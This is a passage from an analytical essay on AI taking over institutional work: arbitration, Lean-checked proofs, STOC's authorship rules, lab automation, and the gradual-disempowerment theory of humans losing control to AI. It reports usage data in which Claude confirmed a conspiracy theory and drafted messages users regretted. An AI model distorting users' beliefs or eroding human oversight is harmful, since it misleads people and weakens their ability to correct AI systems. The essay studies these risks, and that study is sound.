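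Consent in arbitration is also weaker than it appears. Osman consented through a national agreement that its association had negotiated with the health minister and that bound every member. Under that agreement, the parties would choose an arbitrator together from a list, so nobody had consented to an AI. The AAA expects to extend its system to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government, and parties can agree to use it before any dispute arises. A phone company could then put AI arbitration in its standard contract, and a customer who ticked the box to accept would have had about as much choice as the benefit claimant.

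Such a customer might have little recourse if something went wrong. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with a video game company. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether this was true, because the case raised no question of federal law and the dispute was worth less than the required $75,000. The legal scholar David Horton told Bloomberg Government that American courts can rarely examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. Osman's victory in Quebec may therefore be hard to repeat in the United States.

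Consent would add much legitimacy to an AI's decision only if each party gave it after the dispute began, knew what the AI would do, and could get a human arbitrator at no extra cost. The AAA's current rules come fairly close to meeting these conditions when two construction firms agree to use the AI after a dispute begins. A benefits agency could offer a similar choice by letting claimants pick between an AI decision now and a human reviewer's decision later. But if the wait for a reviewer were six months, only people with savings could afford to choose one.

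### Which cases people report

Rama defended his government's record on tenders by comparing them to surgery. One failed operation becomes a public scandal, he said, while the 60,000 successful ones a year are not news. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, but case reports do overrepresent failures, because governments don't appoint royal commissions to study benefits offices that pay the right people on time.

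Inquiries can't establish how often automated decisions go wrong. If a commission finds 400 wrongful refusals at a disability agency, that is a disaster if the agency refused 1,000 claims, but may be an improvement on human reviewers if it refused 30,000. Inquiries also rarely reveal what would have happened without automation. Australian officials had sometimes averaged people's incomes before Robodebt, so automation multiplied an existing error more than it created a new one.

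Some failures also stay hidden. The lawyer Sarah Reynolds told Bloomberg Government that it is unclear how many arbitrators use AI, because arbitration is confidential. Jeanniot's use of AI was discovered because he cited sources that did not exist, and Robodebt ended partly because some recipients found lawyers. If a system made subtler mistakes about people who never complained, there would be no case to report.

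Case reports are better at testing whether a safeguard can be relied on than at measuring how often it fails. One well-documented failure, such as Robodebt, is enough to show that a right of appeal doesn't guarantee the correction of a bad rule. The Dutch affair showed the same about human review. Neither case shows that appeals or reviewers usually fail. Learning that would require figures from institutions that have had no public failures. De Gemeente could start by counting how often its caseworkers overrule Avola and how often they are right to do so.

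## Case reports from mathematics, computer science and AI laboratories in 2026

Nobody in De Gemeente counts Avola's errors, so the caseworkers there may still be catching some. Mathematicians are losing this reason to check a machine's work, because another machine can now check it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-produced mathematics papers, many of them with computer-checked proofs. Theorems don't decide whether someone goes to prison or loses an allowance, so these cases show what people do when an institution coerces no one and no longer needs their judgment to get correct results.

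### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, the code won't compile, meaning the computer rejects it. A human referee may spend months on a long proof and still miss a gap, but if the Lean code compiles, the theorem it states is proved, even if no person has followed the argument.

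A theorem proved in Lean may not be the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that covers all of them is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement but would reject any proof of it, so people would soon notice the mistake. Stating a theorem too weakly is more dangerous, because the weaker theorem may be true, and Lean will then accept its proof.

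Checking a statement can take a lot of work. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the statement fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But it means people trust the statement partly because Axiom's system proved it.

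OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of its results. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that a computer had checked the main result.

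Outsiders may also lack the computing power to check a proof. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Xena author tried to compile its 13 million lines and ran out of memory. He could finish only after Anthropic gave him access to a much larger machine.

### What five experts had left to judge

On 26 October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and explains that the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would help turn the manuscripts into understanding.

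On 3 November, five experts reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that they were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 12 November they had accepted the Lean version, although the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

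In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, but they had to judge whether it proved the announced theorem. At first, OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

An AI might also have suggested those tests, but physicists would still have had to agree that passing the tests was what they meant by Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, the parties to an AI arbitration have to confirm that the system has understood their case.

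The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Lean cannot detect this because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas. Credit matters to the researchers who had them because it affects who gets jobs and grants. An AI could search the literature for missing credit, so people may not keep this task either.

The hardest dispute was over the committee's power to delay releases. It caused considerable controversy by withholding OpenAI's material while checking it. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is useful, but they conceded that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it" and want the physics community to decide through open discussion. Until it does, they will not delay releases, and they published everything they still held, marked as unassessed.

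This concession follows Estlund's distinction between knowing better and being in charge. The five were well qualified to check the proof, but that did not entitle them to decide when other physicists could see it. OpenAI had also approached them, so their position is a little like that of Facebook's Oversight Board, whose authority Lazar denied because the company had created it. Nine mathematicians have formed a more independent group, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). They are unpaid, will advise any AI company that asks, and plan to publish their recommendations, which companies are free to ignore.

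### Authors who can explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warned that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important problems they don't understand. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC has listed 1,665 submissions for that year. If three members of the 99-person programme committee read each paper, each member would have to read about 50 papers in 13 weeks.

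The committee voted for several rules, which it regards as experiments:

- All authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the paper.
- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must make their submissions public.
- An author must appear in a video, usually 20 to 30 minutes long, and explain the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but reviewers must evaluate the work themselves.

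The limit of five did not keep submissions near their old level, though there might have been even more without it. The video changes an author's position more. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should show the authors' own understanding and may not add a missing proof or correct an error. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so STOC could now turn away a correct and important theorem because no author can explain it well. This is hard to reconcile with STOC's promise in the call for papers that the written paper would remain the main object of review.

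That is easier to defend at a conference than it would be elsewhere. People attend partly to question the speakers, and the paper stays public, so the theorem remains available. But the rules may be unfair to some authors. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, warns that videos could disadvantage non-native English speakers and strengthen unconscious bias. The limit of five might also hurt students whose adviser works on many papers.

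A video also can't show who had the ideas. Someone could have an AI write a proof, spend a month learning it with the AI's help, and then explain it well. If STOC wants authors who understand their results, this person deserves to pass.

AI could also take over explaining results. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts, and predicted that people would eventually understand them and write clearer versions. But he also mentioned that his fellow blogger Lance Fortnow had asked Claude for a clearer version of one proof and got one. An explanation succeeds only if somebody understands it, so mathematicians would still have the role of understanding results even if AI wrote every explanation.

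### Testing what candidates understand

University departments face the same problem when they hire. Theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so their papers never showed who had contributed most. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects authors to word their AI disclosures carefully, or even misleadingly, once jobs depend on what they disclose. Recommendation letters help less than they used to because AI seems to have written many of them.

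Fortnow quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty under which hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly how well candidates understand these works, for instance through a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard.

Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes the limit on papers as already widespread in Europe, where German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few publications. A limit does not guarantee that anyone reads the papers. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate for a single paper, and he isn't sure it was always read. The proposal may also favour older candidates. Someone who wrote 20 papers before July 2026 can submit all of them and three more, while someone who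 starts a doctorate now can submit only three.

Fortnow suggests that AI could read applications more thoroughly than professors do and interview candidates about their research, although he suspects departments would be uneasy about it. A candidate from a little-known university might gain from the closer reading. But professors would get less practice judging work, and Yao thinks people need that practice to keep governing what they delegate.

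STOC's rules and the hiring proposal both base a researcher's standing on understanding results and vouching for them, rather than on producing them. This is a more demanding role than that of the disability agency's reviewers, who sign letters without anyone asking what they understood. It is still an aspiration, because STOC will not announce its decisions until February 2027, and Fortnow reports what the faculty group recommends, not what departments have done.

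### What AI laboratories report about their own staff

AI laboratories have unusually good tools for automating their own employees' work. According to Decrypt's October 2026 report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

OpenAI reports how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates, with tasks grouped by how long they would take a person:

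| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

DeepMind's 12% figure for AI working alone is a share of code changes, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a share of tasks, each of which may involve many changes. Neither is a share of working time, and neither measures how much judgment people contributed. An engineer who redesigns a program and one who tells the agent to try again might both count as steering it.

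In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described people as setting research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When the company published newer figures in November, it added that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). On this account, people would keep the decisions about aims while AI did more of the work. But this is the company's description of itself, and to test it outsiders would need to know, for example, how often researchers reject the experiments that agents propose.

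Companies' accounts can also shift in emphasis. In October, DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if AI now does much of the work needed to keep progress steady.

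Having employees make all the important decisions would give them standing, but it would not give the public any. OpenAI itself wrote that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend partly on informed democratic choices, which its researchers cannot make on everyone's behalf.

### What public institutions can borrow

Mathematicians can stop checking every step of a proof without losing accuracy because Lean checks the steps for them. No such check exists for the decision on Daniel's parole, or for whether a panic attack is "good cause" for missing an examination. Someone has to understand these cases to judge whether the decision is right, so people can't leave correctness to a checker and concentrate on understanding.

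Public agencies can still use the distinction between a valid calculation and the right question. Robodebt's arithmetic would have passed any check, but the decision to average people's income was wrong. Outside experts could have written a test like those of the Yang–Mills committee, using a case such as the waiter who lost his job halfway through the year, and the program would have failed it before anyone received a letter.

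The disability agency could also adapt STOC's video. It might pick ten of each reviewer's refusals at random each year and ask the reviewer to explain them to a colleague without looking at the AI's draft. At 20 minutes each, 100 explanations would take about 33 hours. They would show whether reviewers had formed an opinion, though not whether the opinion was right. STOC may reject a paper because of a poor talk, but the agency could not fairly refuse a claimant because her reviewer explained the decision poorly. It would have to ask someone else to read the file.

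The researchers who set STOC's rules belong to the community that has to follow them, and some may submit papers themselves. Claimants have no comparable say in how an agency reviews their claims. An agency also could not give each claim the attention that the Yang–Mills proof received, since five experts spent more than two weeks on one theorem. It could give that much attention to the few rules that decide thousands of claims, and Robodebt's error was in a rule of this kind.

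## Theory and usage data on whether institutions keep serving people they no longer need

OpenAI asked outside experts to examine its Yang–Mills theorem because it needed them to confirm that it was the right theorem. People who have something an institution needs can usually get it to listen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve ordinary people partly because they need what those people provide, and that AI could end this need without anyone seizing power or repealing any rights.

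### The argument from dependence

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases count for less too.
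4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If people lose influence over all of them together, they may never regain it, and in the worst case they could not secure even what they need to live.

Governments depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police who will follow orders, and for officials to run their offices. A government that ruins its workers loses revenue, and one that orders police to fire on a crowd risks their refusal. If AI systems earned the taxable profits, guarded the streets and ran government offices, a government would have less reason to fear lost revenue or disobedience. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from resources such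 as oil and so have less reason to give citizens a say.

A minister who wanted the disability agency to refuse everyone with panic attacks once needed 42 reviewers to cooperate, and some of them might have read the rule generously or told a journalist. An AI system that decides every claim removes that obstacle. Human staff were never a dependable obstacle, though. Dutch officials, for example, enforced the all-or-nothing rule on childcare allowance for years.

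Formal rights could survive all this. Citizens would still vote and parliament would still pass laws, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares this with what happened to kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads. According to the interview's introduction, liberal democracy is recent and probably owes something to the Industrial Revolution.

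The timing fits the theory, but dependence can't be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union needed its workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did, but gave them no free elections.

### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to defend themselves, for instance by voting for laws that protect their incomes. They doubt that this will be enough, because the economy, culture and the state can each weaken people's influence over the other two.

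Suppose parliament taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. The companies now supply much of the state's revenue, so ministers listen when they threaten to leave. The companies also pay for campaigns against the tax, and the AI systems that produce most news and entertainment make the tax seem old-fashioned. Parliament lowers it, which leaves the companies with more money for the next campaign and the public with less, so people can lose power even if nobody wants them to.

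But feedback can also work in people's favour. Voters who still have money can pay for media that defend their interests, and those media can help elect a government that protects their money. The links between the three systems are a reason to expect any change to grow, but they don't determine its direction. The argument therefore depends heavily on its third step, that people lose influence when institutions stop needing their work.

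### Deliberation as a cost

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how this could happen inside a government. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible dangers. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make it worse. Governments then have to react quickly, and careful discussion among officials starts to look too slow, so they cut it and hand more decisions to AI. The officials who remain get less practice and are less able to question what the AI decides, which makes handing over further decisions look even more sensible.

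Sahoo also expects specialists in long-term risks to leave or to spend their time on emergencies. Meanwhile, the values that people built into the AI systems stay fixed even as public opinion changes.

Reversing the process would be hard to justify in any single year. To return to 42 reviewers, the agency would have to hire and train 32 people to do work that the AI already did for almost nothing.

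In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as ways to contest decisions only delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures follow from the model's assumed rates of decline, which nobody has measured in a real ministry, so they are not forecasts. The timing depends heavily on those rates. For example, capacity that shrinks by 4% a year halves in 17 years, but at 2.3% a year it takes 30.

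Sahoo's proposed remedy doesn't depend on the dates. Governments would protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems. They would also require people to deliberate over some important decisions, even where AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. Yao gave a similar reason for leaving hard cases to newcomers.

### Expertise, dissent and colleagues

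The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press.

Replacing employees with AI weakens an institution's expertise. When one employee takes over from another, know-how passes between them and changes a little to suit new circumstances. The institution loses this handover when AI takes over instead. The remaining staff lose their skills if the AI is usually right, and spend their time repairing its mistakes if it is often wrong.

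AI also removes occasions for dissent. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a computer error. Unlike an AI system, which has nothing to lose, people who object in this way risk their careers.

Finally, AI isolates people from their colleagues. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", meaning AI output that creates more work than it saves. Of these workers, 54% saw the colleague who sent it as less creative than before, and 42% as less trustworthy. This shows that workers resent bad AI output, and their resentment may fade as the output improves.

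Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI systems rarely produce truly original ideas. AI work in mathematics in autumn 2026 has made that claim outdated, but the point about dissent doesn't depend on it. A reviewer who resigns rather than apply a cruel rule makes other people take notice. An AI system might also refuse, but the ministry could retrain it over a weekend.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to be. A person who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Paul Horwitz, who discusses both papers in a 2026 review for Jotwell, adds that commitment to institutions and their rules was already declining, and likens AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some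 time, but they offer no measurements to separate AI's effect from the earlier decline.

### Whether rights depend on being useful

The disability agency is evidence against the theory. It pays people because they can't work, and many of them couldn't serve in the military either. They can still vote, own property and take the agency to a tribunal. Pensioners have the same rights and often considerable political influence.

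Someone who accepts the theory could answer that these people benefit from the influence of others. Workers support a disability allowance because they might need it one day, or because a parent or child does, and the state needs the workers. If this is right, claimants would lose their protection once workers lost their influence. Present-day examples can't settle the matter, because every state still needs most of its people. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a new source of income. But it has always needed its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

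Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. If people lose their wages, the income from AI still has to go to somebody, by default the owners of capital. If AI systems ever earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Davidson agrees that most people might lose influence, but he doubts that the leaders of states and AI companies would, as long as AI is aligned, meaning it does what people intend. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough leaders to reach an agreement. He guesses that a world in which aligned AI leaves everybody powerless is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

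A refusal affects a claimant in much the same way whether a few people hold all the power or nobody does. But she could do more about it if power lies with a small group of owners, because they can face lawsuits, taxes and strikes by anyone whose work they still need.

Defenders of the theory have replied that property is safe only while the state enforces it. They argue that people without wages would depend on the state's goodwill much more than workers do now, because workers who lose their savings can earn more, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. They also argue that someone can keep formal power but lose actual influence. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, for example, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them.

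The example of the king shows that an office can keep its title after losing its power. It is weaker as an example of losing power without noticing, because Parliament's side executed Charles I and its supporters later drove out James II.

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors replied to a critic who had listed assumptions under which people would stay in control. The author could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of the assumptions failed completely, but expected the one about AI rights to fail first. AI systems with a right to own property could keep income that Davidson expects to go to people.

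Davidson also argues that aligned AI could make citizens stronger, since each person could have an AI that represented their political interests. Refusing to hand decisions to a more competent and less selfish system might, in Davidson's view, be a grave mistake. Because the process would be slow, people would have time to study it and respond, with AI's help.

An adviser that found an obscure regulation and wrote a claimant's appeal would help her, but the theory is about leverage, which she gains only if the tribunal can overrule the agency and the agency has a reason to obey. Votes can supply that reason even if nobody's labour is needed, provided that governments still leave office when they lose elections. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments would do so if they no longer needed citizens' taxes or the army's consent.

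### What 1.5 million conversations show

The best usage data so far come from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to write to the authorities, and the letter might misstate that person's position.

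A person's true values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving value judgments or actions were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software development.

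Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people had adopted distorted beliefs, and some had acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship over a conspiracy theory Claude had confirmed. In 0.018%, people had acted against their values, typically by sending a message Claude wrote, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

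Among conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The mix of people who send feedback may have changed, so this doesn't establish a general rise. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so an agency could not rely on its staff's satisfaction to detect the problem.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to institutions through competition between people who work with AI and people who work without it. If those using AI win because they are faster, but their work doesn't reflect their values, they suggest that important work will drift away from what people care about. Their data don't test this. A reviewer who signs a refusal without reading the file, and who would have opposed it if he had, fits their definition of a distorted action, but he would not appear in a sample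 of consumer chats. The definition also excludes most loss of skill, which is central to Hartzog and Silbey's argument.

The low rates also give an agency little reassurance. Chatbot users make many different mistakes, but a single system at the agency could repeat the same mistake in thousands of files.

### Observations that would test the theory

Handing work to AI does not by itself prove that people have lost power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep effective rights to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An agency could check whether it still has these.

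An institution could start by measuring the share of decisions its officials could still make unaided. Each year, reviewers might decide 200 claims without the AI, and a panel could then examine the same claims at length. A drop in agreement between reviewers and the panel from 85% of claims in the first year to 60% five years later would support Sahoo's account of lost capacity, while steady agreement would count against it.

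A fall in the overturn rate on appeal would be as ambiguous as a low reversal rate among reviewers, so the tribunal would also need to be tested with files that contain known mistakes. If it corrected 80 of 100 such files one year and 40 a few years later, appeals would have become weaker, whatever the overall overturn rate.

These tests concern skill and standing inside institutions, but the claim about dependence needs evidence about whole states. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and its role in making policy. Researchers could then ask whether governments that come to rely on AI profits instead of taxes on wages cut benefits, ignore court rulings or restrict voting more than otherwise similar governments do. The theory would look weaker if policy in these states still changed when governments lost elections. If ministers and owners could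 still redirect the AI systems but voters could not, Davidson's prediction of concentrated power would fit better than the prediction that everyone loses control.

Asking people whether they feel in control would not be enough, because participants in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment felt less in control after just reading about AI in government.

Sahoo warns that the loss would be too gradual to notice. The theory would be very hard to test if no change were visible until recovery was impossible, so the early measurements matter most. The agency would need to record how well its reviewers decide unaided while it still employs people who learned the job without AI.
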